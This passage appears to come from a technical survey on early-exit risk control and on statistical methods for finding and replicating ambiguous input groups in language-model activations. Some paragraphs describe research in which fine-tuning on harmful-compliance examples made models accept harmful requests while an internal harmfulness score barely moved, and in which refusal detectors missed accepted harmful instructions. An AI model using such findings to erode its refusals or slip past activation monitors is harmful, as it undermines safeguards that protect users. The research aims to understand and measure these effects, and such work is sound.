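In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues studied how to choose an exit threshold with a statistical guarantee. They focused mainly on misleading context, such as worked examples with wrong labels. Given such context, models often answer better at an intermediate layer than at the last one, so stopping early can improve accuracy as well as save time.

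The baseline is the model's answer without any context. The loss is the error of the early-exit answer minus the baseline's error, so it is 1 if the context turned a right answer into a wrong one, $-1$ if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. If confidence is too low at every layer, the system gives the baseline answer.

They chose the threshold with Learn-then-Test, which tests candidate thresholds on a calibration set. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) explains that this procedure keeps a chosen risk below a target with a stated confidence, whereas a related method, conformal risk control, bounds the expected risk. Here the risk is the average loss on new inputs from the same distribution as the calibration data.

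Learn-then-Test requires losses between 0 and 1, so earlier work set negative losses to zero. Wynn and colleagues instead rescaled the loss and the target together, so cases where context helped still lower the average. Suppose context helps on three questions (a loss of $-1$ each) and hurts on one (a loss of $+1$). The average loss is $-0.5$. Setting the negative losses to zero raises it to $+0.25$, and a target of 0.05 would then rule out the threshold that produced these results.

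They tested their method on eight classification tasks with four Llama models, and on question answering with T5-Large. The average loss stayed within the target for every model and task. At a target of 0.05, the method used 53 per cent fewer layers on the classification tasks than the version that drops negative losses. On the question-answering test, SQuAD v2.0, it used up to 81.8 per cent fewer. These savings are relative to that older calibration method, not to running the full network.

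Counting gains also weakens the guarantee, because help on some inputs can offset harm on others. A threshold that corrects 30 per cent of the answers and spoils another 30 per cent has an average loss of zero. Wynn and colleagues note that their method protects the average case and not specific worst-case prompts, and they leave rare, high-stakes failures to future work.

The experiments also don't allow exits in the first half of the layers, where the models were often confident in wrong answers. This fits with what Shi and colleagues found in Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, where the correct option ranked first only after more than half of the layers. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether it is safe to act on a truly shallow layer.

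### High agreement, wrong answers

Other methods aim for agreement with the full model. *FlexEE* (2026) sets a threshold for each layer so that at least a chosen share of the early predictions above it match the final output. This target counts every token that differs from the full model's as equally bad.

Kaplan tested what this can hide. He gave three models 60 simple arithmetic problems, first with all layers and then with a possible exit halfway through the network. The table shows how many problems each model solved, with the share of tokens that it produced early in brackets:

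| Model | All layers | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 (55%) | 11 (46%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 (69%) | 34 (57%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 (78%) | 40 (74%) |

At a threshold of 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B had an acceptance rate of 87.4 per cent on arithmetic, the highest of the seven kinds of text that Kaplan tested. Its solutions had about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five gave the answer. Agreement would still be 97.5 per cent if all five were wrong and every other token were right. The measure is also lenient at these five tokens, because many different digits can be plausible just before the model writes one.

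Calibration can produce a riskier threshold than those in the table. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kaplan looked for the lowest threshold at which 90 per cent of early tokens were acceptable. On arithmetic it was 0.30, which let the model produce 96 per cent of its tokens early. Yet the model failed on 50 of the 60 problems even at the stricter threshold of 0.7.

Most tokens in a solution have an action gap near zero, and a few have a very large one. A token's gap also includes its effect on later tokens, because the model continues from what it has written. When Kaplan had a 24-layer model produce every token from layer 12, the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens.

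The test is small, and the problems are easy enough that all three models solved every one at full depth. Kaplan has no comparable measure of harm for text without a checkable answer. But his results still show that high agreement with the full model doesn't guarantee correct answers.

### How often and how badly

Wang separates the two quantities. Let $c$ be the saving from each early stop, $\rho$ the share of inputs on which the system stops early, and $r$ the share on which it both stops early and takes a different action than it would have taken later. Let $\eta$ be the average loss in those changed cases. Assuming that a stop which leaves the action unchanged loses nothing, the net value of stopping early is

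$$c\rho - r\eta.$$

Suppose the system always stops early, which saves 1 per input but has a 2 per cent chance of changing the action and losing 100. The net value is $1 - 0.02 \times 100 = -1$ per input, so the system would do better never to stop early. If a changed action lost only 10, at the same 2 per cent chance, the net value would be $+0.8$. The system breaks even at a loss of 50.

Lowering the frequency of changed actions only raises the loss needed to cancel the savings. At one changed action in 10,000, a loss of more than 10,000 still cancels them. Wang proves that as long as $r$ is above zero, knowing $\rho$ and $r$ exactly sets no lower limit on the net value, because a large enough loss can push it below any given number. In Wang's training states, the stopping rule that changed fewer decisions had the worse net value.

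A guarantee on value therefore needs an assumption about severity. If no changed action can lose more than $B$, the net value is at least $c\rho - Br$. If instead the average squared gap is at most $M$, the net value is at least $c\rho - \sqrt{Mr}$. With $c = \rho = 1$, $r = 0.02$ and $M = 25$, this second bound is $1 - \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.29$.

For questions where every wrong answer is equally harmful, a limit on $B$ is easy to justify, and the frequency of wrong answers measures the harm directly. The frequency of *changed* answers can overstate the harm, because the early answer is sometimes better, as with Wynn and colleagues' misleading examples. Setting a limit is much harder for an agent that might delete a production database.

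If the harm can be measured as a cost between 0 and a credible maximum, one can calibrate on it directly. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) describes how conformal risk control can then bound the expected cost, for example in dollars. But rare, severe losses require a lot of calibration data. If each harmful change loses $100, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the expected loss is below $0.50 means showing that fewer than 0.5 per cent of inputs lead to a harmful change. That takes about 600 calibration inputs with no harmful changes. If each harmful change loses $10,000, it takes about 60,000.

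## How are ambiguous groups of inputs found with a fixed threshold?

An ambiguous group is a set of inputs that a shallow readout cannot assign to one action under a stated threshold. Researchers can find such groups in three ways. A pair search finds inputs that lie close together but lead to different actions. An undecided score finds inputs for which a shallow predictor of the action has low confidence. Clustering sorts the shallow vectors into groups, and researchers then check whether all the inputs in each group lead to the same action. These procedures can flag entirely different inputs on the same data.

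In all of these methods, researchers choose the readout and the threshold on a development set, then apply both once to a separate target set. They also need the model's final action for every development input, which they get by running the model to the end under a fixed decoding rule.

### Searching for close pairs

The pair search takes a readout at layer $\ell$, a distance $d$, the final action of every input and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which is the threshold. It returns a list of aliased pairs.

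1. On the development set, choose the readout, the distance and $\varepsilon$, and fix them.
2. Run the model to the end on every target input, saving the readout at layer $\ell$ and the final action.
3. Compute the distance between every two target inputs and keep the pairs that are at most $\varepsilon$ apart.
4. Flag the kept pairs whose final actions differ.

To find groups instead of pairs, one can take each input's neighbourhood (all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of it) and flag the neighbourhood if, say, at least 20 per cent of its members lead to an action other than the most common one there.

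The pair search applies the definition of aliasing directly, but its counts need a baseline. If the model complies with 80 per cent of the inputs and refuses the rest, two inputs drawn at random lead to different actions $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32$ per cent of the time. If close pairs also lead to different actions 32 per cent of the time, closeness at that layer does not help predict the action.

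The collision search by Nikolaou and colleagues was a pair search without step 4. It found no pairs within its fixed threshold of $10^{-6}$, so a search for aliasing needs a larger threshold. It also needs families of related prompts, like the questions about 13 and 14, because a random sample of ordinary prompts may contain few close pairs.

### Flagging inputs on which a predictor is undecided

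This procedure needs a score $f$ that predicts the action from the shallow readout, such as a linear probe $f(x) = w \cdot r_\ell(x) + b$. The sign of the score determines which of two actions is predicted. The procedure lists the inputs whose scores are within a fixed threshold $t$ of zero.

1. On one part of the development set, fit $f$ to the final actions.
2. On the rest of the development set, choose $t$, then fix both $f$ and $t$.
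3. Compute $f$ for every target input and flag those with $|f(x)| \le t$.

Step 3 doesn't require the final action, so a system can do it while the model is still running. With more than two actions, the gap between the two highest scores can replace $|f|$.

The flagged inputs do not have to resemble each other. A linear score measures position along a single direction, so two vectors can both score near zero and be far apart in every other direction. The flagged inputs are all hard cases for this predictor, but they may be hard for unrelated reasons.

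The procedure also misses aliased inputs on which the predictor is confidently wrong. If the Euclidean distance between two readouts is at most $\varepsilon$, their linear scores differ by at most $\lVert w \rVert \varepsilon$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of $w$. So if one score is more than $\lVert w \rVert \varepsilon$ from zero, both scores have the same sign, and the predictor gives the same action for both inputs. If the actions differ, the predictor must be wrong about one of them, and the procedure flags neither input if both scores are more than $t$ from zero.

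Suppose a shallow probe has learned to predict refusal from violent words. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives "how to kill the lights in my room?" as an example of a harmless request. The probe might confidently predict a refusal, even though the model complies. Listing the development inputs that the probe's score gets wrong by a wide margin would reveal such cases, and a pair search could start from them.

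### Clustering and looking for mixed actions

Clustering uses the shallow readouts and the final actions. A common method is k-means, which places $k$ centres to minimise the average squared distance from each readout to its nearest centre. A cluster's minority share is the fraction of its members whose action differs from the cluster's most common one. The output is a list of mixed clusters, meaning those whose minority share reaches a threshold $q$.

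1. Cluster the development readouts and save the centres.
2. On the development set, choose $q$ and a minimum cluster size, and fix them.
3. Assign every target input to its nearest saved centre.
4. Using the final actions of the target inputs, flag each large enough cluster whose minority share is at least $q$.

Every input ends up in exactly one cluster, but inputs in the same cluster may be far apart. With a single centre, for example, the whole data set is one cluster, and the fact that its inputs lead to different actions is not evidence of aliasing.

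The following six inputs show how much the procedures' results can differ. Each readout has two numbers, and $f$ is the first. Positive values of $f$ predict refusal.

| Input | Readout | Final action |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3.0, 0) | refuse |
| B | (3.1, 0) | comply |
| C | (0.1, 5) | refuse |
| D | (−0.1, −5) | comply |
| E | (−3.0, 0) | comply |
| F | (−3.2, 0) | comply |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the pair search flags A and B. With $t = 0.5$, the undecided score flags C and D, although they are about 10 apart and both are predicted correctly. It doesn't flag B, where the prediction is confident but wrong. Clustering with four centres groups A with B and E with F, puts C and D in separate clusters, and flags only the cluster of A and B.

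### Setting a threshold and freezing it

For the pair search, one can set $\varepsilon$ at the first percentile of the distances between random pairs of development inputs, so that two inputs count as alike only if they are closer than 99 per cent of random pairs. For the undecided score, one can take the smallest $t$ for which the predictor is right on 95 per cent of the inputs whose scores lie beyond it. For clustering, $q$ can depend on the loss from a wrong action. If the value of each action is known, the loss $\min(a, b)$ from giving a whole group one action can replace the minority share.

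To freeze a threshold, researchers record its value, not just the method for calculating it, and use that value unchanged on the target set. If they recompute the first percentile on the target set, about 1 per cent of pairs will always count as close, however the data have changed. With a frozen value, the share can be 0.2 or 6 per cent, and a large shift from 1 per cent suggests that the two sets differ.

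Everything else that affects the distances or actions has to stay fixed too:

- **Layer.** Among the prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues compared in Llama-3.1-8B, a tolerance of 0.1 would merge at least one pair at the first layer and none at the middle one.
- **Number format.** In Phi-4-mini-instruct, the smallest distance at the last layer was 8.8 with 32-bit weights, 21.0 with 8-bit weights and 18.4 with 4-bit weights, as Nikolaou and colleagues also report.
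- **Prompt template.** Chat models receive a few special tokens after the user's text. When Zhao and colleagues left these out, Llama3-Instruct-8B refused 58.9 per cent of a set of harmful requests instead of 96 per cent.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found that the smallest distances between prompts in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models grew with depth because the vectors got longer. The distances stayed roughly stable across layers when divided by a typical vector length for each layer. A tolerance stated as a fraction of that length is therefore more likely to suit several layers. The same fraction may not suit another family of models, since the scaled distances differed between LLaMA and Qwen by a roughly constant offset. These measurements come from the prompts that were hardest to separate and don't take actions into account, so they help with choosing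 the scale of $\varepsilon$ but not its value.

Small numerical errors can also move a pair of vectors across the threshold $\varepsilon$. If rounding moves each vector by up to $r$, it can change the distance between two vectors by up to $2r$, so any pair whose distance is within $2r$ of $\varepsilon$ could be affected. Von Strauss uses the same argument to prove that different vectors stay different if each moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two.

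Groups found with a fixed threshold can still become out of date when the model changes. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but a score computed from their internal vectors at the end of the request hardly changed. A fixed threshold on that score would put the requests in the same group as before, even though the models' actions had changed. The final actions therefore need to be recorded again after any further training.

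### What moving the threshold does

Raising $\varepsilon$ or $t$ can only add inputs, never remove them. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, shows how quickly a group can grow. At each position in a text, Mabrok measured the margin, which is the logit of the model's most probable next token minus the logit of the runner-up. The sample was small, about 1,800 positions from Wikipedia articles. These are the thresholds at which a given share of positions would be flagged in the smallest of the six models tested and in one of the larger ones:

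| Share flagged | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OPT-1.3B (1.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 25% | 0.228 | 0.297 |
| 50% | 0.487 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.856 | 1.047 |
| 95% | 1.484 | 1.703 |

For small thresholds, the share of positions flagged grew almost in proportion to the threshold in all six models. The same threshold can flag different shares in different models. For example, 51 per cent of positions in GPT-2 have a margin below 0.5, compared with under 40 per cent in OPT-1.3B.

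Mabrok's figures give the size of the group but not its purity. For neighbourhoods and clusters, purity is the share of members that lead to the most common action. This measure doesn't work for the undecided score, because a band around zero includes inputs from both sides and may contain equal numbers of both actions at any width. A better measure for that score is how often the predictor is right within the band.

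Suppose that a score $f$ is right with probability $1/(1 + e^{-|f|})$ and that its values are spread evenly from $-5$ to 5:

| $t$ | Inputs flagged | Predictor right on flagged inputs | Predictor right on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 56% | 90% |
| 1 | 20% | 62% | 92% |
| 2 | 40% | 72% | 96% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% | – |

At a threshold of 0.5, the group is small and the predictor does little better than a coin flip on it, but the group contains only 32 per cent of the predictor's errors. At 2, it contains 82 per cent of them, but also many inputs that the predictor handles well. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary flag.

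In a pair search, widening $\varepsilon$ brings the mix of actions in every neighbourhood closer to the overall mix. If the model refuses 20 per cent of all inputs, a neighbourhood that contains the whole data set has a minority share of 20 per cent. The procedure would flag it, but the result would reflect the overall refusal rate rather than the layer.

### How tuning on the evaluation data manufactures groups

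Suppose a model refuses every input with a probability of 20 per cent, regardless of its cluster, so that no cluster is more ambiguous than any other. A cluster of ten inputs still has a 3.3 per cent chance of at least five refusals, so about three out of 100 such clusters will look evenly split or mostly refused. If a researcher sees these results and then sets $q$ to pick out those three, the selection reflects only noise, because new inputs assigned to the same clusters would again be refused about 20 per cent of the time.

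Trying many settings makes this worse. Suppose a test wrongly finds ambiguous groups 5 per cent of the time when there are none. With twenty independent combinations of layer, readout and threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. Real combinations are not fully independent, so the figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

A result can narrowly miss a threshold that was fixed in advance. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, wrote down every criterion before running the corresponding test. One test asked whether words with related meanings have more similar vectors than other pairs of words. For Phi-3-mini, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong by chance) was about 0.054 at layers 8 to 32 after correction for 60 tests, just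 above the usual limit of 0.05. Cárdenas Piepereit reports this result as borderline instead of raising the limit to 0.06 afterwards, which would have made it positive. Wang (2026), in *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics*, followed a similar rule in experiments on saved training states and kept negative and mixed results without revising any threshold.

Freezing the threshold prevents researchers from fitting it to the target set. A group can still appear in that set by chance, so researchers also need to check the groups on independent data.

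### Two published rules

Mabrok suggests the fifth percentile of the margin as an "effective ambiguity threshold". Zhao and colleagues use a threshold of zero between two cluster centres. They average the vectors of harmful instructions that the model refused to get one centre, and those of harmless instructions that it accepted to get the other. For a new instruction with vector $h$ at layer $\ell$, the score is

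$$s_\ell(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

A positive score puts the instruction in the refused-harmful cluster, and a negative one puts it in the accepted-harmless cluster.

| | Mabrok | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | next-token logits at the last layer | one position's vector, at every layer |
| Threshold | fifth percentile, 0.041 to 0.055 | 0 |
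| Basis for the threshold | the same positions that it flags | equal similarity to both centres |
| Output | the 5 per cent of positions nearest to a tie | every instruction assigned to a cluster |

Neither rule identifies ambiguous groups at a shallow layer without changes. Mabrok's threshold is part of the undecided-score procedure, but it applies to the model's final prediction and flags 5 per cent of positions by construction. To adapt it, one would compute the margin from a predictor at a shallow layer, take the margin's fifth percentile on the development set, and keep that value fixed.

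Mabrok notes that the fifth percentile is nearly the same in all six models and interprets this as a floor of ambiguity in language that larger models can't remove, but the evidence for this is thin. In each model, the fifth percentile is between 8 and 10 per cent of the median, and the model with the highest median also has the highest fifth percentile, so the low end seems to rise somewhat with the rest of the distribution. The largest of these models has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the figures can't show what happens in today's much larger ones.

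Zhao and colleagues' threshold of zero needs no tuning, so it is easy to keep fixed, but it isn't always the best place to divide two clusters. They note that the clusters may be fuzzy and overlap. Suppose, for simplicity, that the clusters lie on a single line. The refused-harmful cluster has its centre at 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the accepted-harmless cluster has its centre at $-2$ and a standard deviation of 0.5. A point at $-0.5$ is closer to the harmless centre. But if both clusters are normally distributed and equally common, the point is about ten times as likely to come from the harmful cluster, because few harmless points lie that far from their centre.

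The rule also leaves no input undecided, so finding ambiguity with it requires checking which actions occur within each cluster. Zhao and colleagues in effect did this for Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. They took harmful instructions that each model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, and checked which cluster centre each kind was closer to on average.

At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful instructions were on average closer to the refused-harmful centre at all layers, so that cluster mixes refused and accepted instructions. At the last token of the template, the same accepted harmful instructions fell on the accepted side, starting at early layers in Llama3 and Qwen2 but only at later layers in Llama2. Changing the token position was therefore enough to separate the two actions without changing the threshold or the instructions.

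The cluster at the end of the instruction is mixed only if its inputs are labelled by the action the model chooses. If the best action is to refuse every harmful request, the harmful instructions that the model accepts belong with those it refuses. A safety filter can use this grouping, but the later position is better for predicting the model's behaviour.

These averages can hide a lot of variation. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that averages the score over all layers at the end of the instruction. It put 93.9 per cent of the harmful instructions that the model had accepted on the harmful side in Llama2, but only 59.3 per cent in Llama3 and 54.6 per cent in Qwen2. They had selected these instructions because the model mishandled them. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the three models refused 96 to 100 per cent, so a cluster of such requests would be nearly pure. How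 mixed a cluster looks therefore depends heavily on how many unusual cases researchers add to the data.

### Closeness within a tolerance doesn't form groups

Inputs can't always be grouped so that two share a group exactly when their readouts are within a fixed tolerance. For example, if three readouts lie at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on a line and the tolerance is 1, the second is within the tolerance of both others, but the first and third are too far apart to share a group. Wang makes the general point in a remark about comparing training states, and it holds for any such distance. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about approximate similarity between value functions.

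Suppose the model refuses the inputs at 0 and 0.8 and complies with the one at 1.6. If all members of a group must be within the tolerance of each other, two divisions are equally good. Dividing the inputs into {0, 0.8} and {1.6} gives no ambiguous group, but dividing them into {0} and {0.8, 1.6} gives one, because the model refuses the input at 0.8 and complies with the one at 1.6. So whether an ambiguous group exists can depend on the order in which a program processes the inputs.

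Merging any two groups that contain a close pair removes this dependence on order, but it can link distant inputs through a chain of close pairs. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an algorithm that merges the clusters of every matching pair, which works because the matching rule is assumed to be transitive. Closeness within a distance tolerance is not transitive. If the tolerance allows a distance of 0.8, 101 inputs spaced 0.8 apart in a line would form a single group whose ends are 80 apart. A long enough chain will usually include inputs that lead to different actions.

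There are several ways to avoid the problem:

- **Report pairs.** The pair search doesn't need groups, and a count of aliased pairs is well defined.
- **Use overlapping neighbourhoods.** Each input has its own neighbourhood, and one input may belong to many. The neighbourhoods can't then be counted as separate discoveries.
- **Use fixed cells or saved centres.** Two inputs belong together if they fall in the same cell of a grid or share a nearest centre. This rule is transitive, but it separates some very close inputs on either side of a boundary.

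*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* proves that some approximate groupings are transitive and limit how much value an agent can lose by acting on them. A grid over the estimated value of each action is a simple example. If every cell is 0.1 wide, all inputs in a cell have nearly the same value for each action, so choosing one action for the whole cell loses little value. A grid over shallow vectors has no such guarantee, because two inputs in the same small cell can have very different action values.

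### When random pairs look alike

Cosine similarity can be close to 1 for almost any two inputs, even though it ignores length and so seems to avoid the problem of scale. Cárdenas Piepereit averaged the vectors over all positions in a text and found a similarity of about 1.000 for practically every pair of words, including random ones. The cause was a single early position with extremely large values that hardly depended on the text. Earlier research had found such outliers at the first token in other transformers.

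One can reproduce the effect with a small calculation. Suppose two prompts have ten positions each, and the vector at the opening position is the same in both and 1,000 long. The other nine vectors in each prompt are 10 long and at right angles to one another, to the opening vector and to all those of the other prompt. The nine add up to a vector of length 30, so the cosine similarity of the two averages is

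$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2 + 30^2} \approx 0.9991.$$

Without the opening position, the similarity is 0. A pair search with a cut-off of 0.99 would therefore match the prompts when that position is included but not when it is left out.

The obvious remedy is to leave the opening position and any special tokens out of the average, as Cárdenas Piepereit did. This changes only the readout, and the model still depends on the opening position. When Cárdenas Piepereit replaced the vector there during text generation, the rest of the output broke down.

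Excluding the opening position doesn't always solve the problem. At layer 8 of Phi-3-mini, twelve pairs of synonyms had an average similarity of 0.689 even with that position excluded, which was below the baseline of 0.805 for arbitrary pairs. A threshold of 0.6 would have counted both kinds of pairs as similar. The threshold should therefore be based on the distribution of similarities between random development pairs at the same layer, not on intuition about what counts as a high cosine similarity.

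Another remedy is centring, which subtracts the development set's average readout from every vector before comparing them, as in the earlier example with $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$. It also works for readouts at a single position, which may share a large component across prompts even when the opening token plays no part. The average has to be fixed along with the threshold, because recomputing it on the target set would change every similarity.

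A search can also use ranks instead of raw values, for example by checking the actions of each input's ten nearest neighbours. In Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison of two models, a measure based on nearest neighbours gave trained models a higher alignment (0.18 to 0.30) than untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06) in the middle layers. A standard measure based on raw values reversed the order (0.01 for trained, 0.8 for untrained), probably because a few very large values dominated it. But every input has ten nearest neighbours, even if they are all far away, so a search based on ranks still needs a maximum distance.

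## How can one check that the groups agree across independent sets of inputs?

An ambiguous group may result from chance, the wording of the prompts or a peculiarity of one model. Repeating the measurement on independent data can rule out some of these explanations, depending on what changes. For example, if researchers only sample new answers to the same prompts, they can't rule out the wording.

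### Four kinds of replication

| What is new | What agreement can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for the same inputs | The groups don't come from noise in the measured actions or values | These inputs may be unusual |
| Inputs from the same source | The rule works for other inputs of this kind | All the inputs may share a template or a telltale word |
| Templates or tasks | The groups don't depend on one way of writing the prompt | The model may be unusual |
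| The model | Other models have similar groups | Models outside the sample may differ |

Collecting new outcomes for the same inputs adds evidence only if the outcomes can vary, as they can when the model samples its tokens or when the best action depends on a noisy reward. Under greedy decoding, a model normally chooses the same action every time, so a second set of chosen actions would match the first.

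New templates are often a much harder test than new inputs. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B to read this decision, mostly using three-line versions of the conversations. A probe trained on the short versions performed near chance on full conversations. However, when they repeated the analysis on full conversations, they again found that the decision was much easier to read after the model had reasoned than before.

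Researchers have to fit a new readout for each new model, because the coordinates of one model's vectors don't correspond to another's. They can only repeat the whole procedure and compare the conclusions. Wang similarly expects that, for saved training states (not layers), the general structure may carry over between model families but thresholds and coefficients will need refitting.

Testing one model on new data does not show whether a result holds for other models. In *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, Yang (2026) generated a dataset three times for one fixed copy of Qwen3-4B and pointed out that the three datasets are not three independent models.

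Even retraining the same model can change a result. Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B three times with the same reward but different random seeds, then measured how much its decisions depended on the content of its written reasoning. The effects were $+0.046$, $-0.070$ and $+0.110$. Each was statistically significant across prompts, but the sign changed between runs. Testing more prompts would have made the estimate for each trained model more precise, but finding the training method's usual effect would require more training runs.

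### Shared and separate inputs

If two banks cover the same inputs, one can check whether each input was flagged in both. If the banks have no inputs in common, researchers apply the rule from one bank to the other, keeping its saved centres and thresholds, and compare the resulting groups by their share of the inputs, minority share, preferred action and average action gap.

A rule can produce similar figures on two sets of inputs while flagging different kinds of input in each. For example, it might flag 12 per cent of the development inputs and 13 per cent of the target inputs, with minority shares of 35 and 33 per cent, even though the development group consists of requests about weapons and the target group of requests about medicine. Reading a sample from both groups is a simple way to check for this.

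*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) describes another way to compare clusters across separate data. The procedure clusters a random 70 per cent of the observations, trains a classifier to predict their cluster labels, and applies it to the remaining 30 per cent. It then clusters that 30 per cent independently and compares the result with the predictions. In one of the paper's two example datasets, four clusters matched well, while in the other, two clusters were mixed up.

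This works because both rules sort the same held-out observations, so group membership can be compared again. It is also a stricter test than carrying one rule over to new inputs, because that rule can work tolerably even if grouping the new inputs on their own would have produced quite different groups.

*Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data* (Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix, 2022) shows that most standard checks on clusters can use a separate validation set, including checks of stability and comparisons with an external variable, one not used in the clustering. For aliasing, the final action is such a variable. Stability alone does not show aliasing, because a cluster can reappear in every dataset and always lead to the same action.

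### Overlap between flagged inputs

When two banks share their inputs, the Jaccard overlap compares the sets $A$ and $B$ that they flag:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard value of two sets is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose each bank flags 45 of the same 100 inputs. If the flags were independent, both banks would flag about $100 \times 0.45 \times 0.45 \approx 20$ inputs, and at least one bank would flag about 70. Chance alone would therefore give a Jaccard value of about $20/70 \approx 0.29$. The number of shared inputs would usually fall between 15 and 25, giving values from 0.20 to 0.38, so an observed value of 0.35 would be weak evidence that the banks agree.

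The Jaccard value expected by chance depends strongly on how many inputs the rule flags. If both banks flag a share $p$, it is roughly $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.03 when they flag 5 per cent and 0.82 when they flag 90 per cent. A value of 0.5 is therefore far above chance in the first case and below chance in the second.

This calculation assumes that every input is equally likely to receive a flag. If one template produces most of the flags, two banks will overlap more than the formula predicts even if they agree on nothing else. To get a fairer baseline, one can shuffle the flags many times among prompts with the same template and calculate the overlap each time.

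### Agreement on the preferred action

Two banks can also differ over which action is better for an input or a group. Let both banks prefer to allow 45 of 100 commands, both prefer to block 25, and disagree on the other 30. Raw agreement is 0.70, but some of it would occur by chance. Scott's pi, a measure developed for comparing people who label the same texts, corrects for this:

$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

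where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The two banks make 200 judgements in total. Of these, $45 + 45 + 30 = 120$ are in favour of allowing, or 60 per cent, and 40 per cent are in favour of blocking. Two judgements drawn at random from this mixture agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so

$$\pi = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.375.$$

The correction matters most when one action is much more common than the other. If the banks both allow 90 commands, both block 2, and disagree on 8, raw agreement is 0.92 but pi is only 0.29. Raw agreement is therefore almost useless for a model that complies with nearly everything.

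Measurement noise can produce moderate agreement even when the preferences are stable. Suppose every command has a fixed best action, and each bank identifies it correctly 82 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The banks agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.82^2 + 0.18^2 \approx 0.70$, the raw agreement in the first example. Measuring each action more often within a bank would raise the agreement if noise is the cause, but not if the two banks really favour different actions.

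### Agreement between clusterings

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one analysis may be cluster 3 in another. The adjusted Rand index avoids this by counting pairs of inputs. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that both clusterings put together, $P$ and $Q$ the numbers that each puts together, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - PQ/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q) - PQ/N}.$$

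The term $PQ/N$ is the number of shared pairs expected by chance for clusters of the given sizes. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones.

For example, suppose two analyses each divide 100 inputs into two clusters of 50. After matching the clusters as well as possible, 80 inputs are in the same cluster both times and 20 have switched. Then $S = 1{,}650$, $P = Q = 2{,}450$ and $N = 4{,}950$, so the index is 0.35. The index can therefore look low even when a fairly large share of inputs stay in the same cluster.

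A clustering procedure may produce different groups each time it is run, even on the same inputs. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves the instructions of cooperating AI agents. For each failure, a language model writes feedback on what should change, then clusters similar feedback. Chu and colleagues repeated the clustering five times on the same feedback. The adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.515 for HotpotQA, a question-answering test, and 0.412 for PUPA, a test of privacy protection.

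Chu and colleagues read these scores as evidence of recurring structure. The scores are above chance, but they also mean that many pairs of items were grouped together in one run and apart in another, even though the inputs were the same. If the researchers had compared only two independent datasets, they might have attributed disagreement caused by the procedure to differences in the data. K-means can also produce different groups when it starts from different random centres, so a study should first measure repeatability on identical inputs.

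Unstable clusters do not always lower performance much. When Chu and colleagues grouped the feedback at random but kept the rest of the system, the final score fell from 95.2 to 94.8 on PUPA and from 73.9 to 71.6 on HotpotQA. These clusters contain written feedback rather than activations, but the comparison shows why a study should check how a grouping affects results as well as which items it puts together.

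Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, developed a measure for separate datasets. It works as follows:

1. Cluster the development inputs into $k$ groups and save the centres.
2. Cluster the target inputs into $k$ groups independently.
3. For each target cluster, find the share of its pairs that the development centres also put together.
4. Take the smallest of these shares.

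Written as a formula, with $T_j$ for the $j$-th target cluster and $n_j$ for its size, the prediction strength is

$$ps(k) = \min_j \frac{1}{n_j(n_j - 1)} \sum_{i \ne i' \in T_j} D_{ii'},$$

where $D_{ii'}$ is 1 if the development centres put inputs $i$ and $i'$ in the same cluster, and 0 otherwise.

Taking the minimum prevents a large stable cluster from hiding a small unstable one. This matters for aliasing because ambiguous groups are often small. If the development centres keep a target cluster of 30 inputs together but split another, of 10 inputs, into 7 and 3, then 24 of the 45 pairs in the smaller cluster stay together, and the prediction strength is 0.53. Pooling the pairs from both clusters would give 0.96.

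Tibshirani and Walther recommend the largest number of clusters whose prediction strength is at least 0.8 or 0.9. With one cluster, prediction strength is always 1, whatever the data. Hierarchical clustering of gene measurements from 85 breast cancer patients gave values of only 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34 for two, three and four clusters, although earlier research had described at least four classes of tumour.

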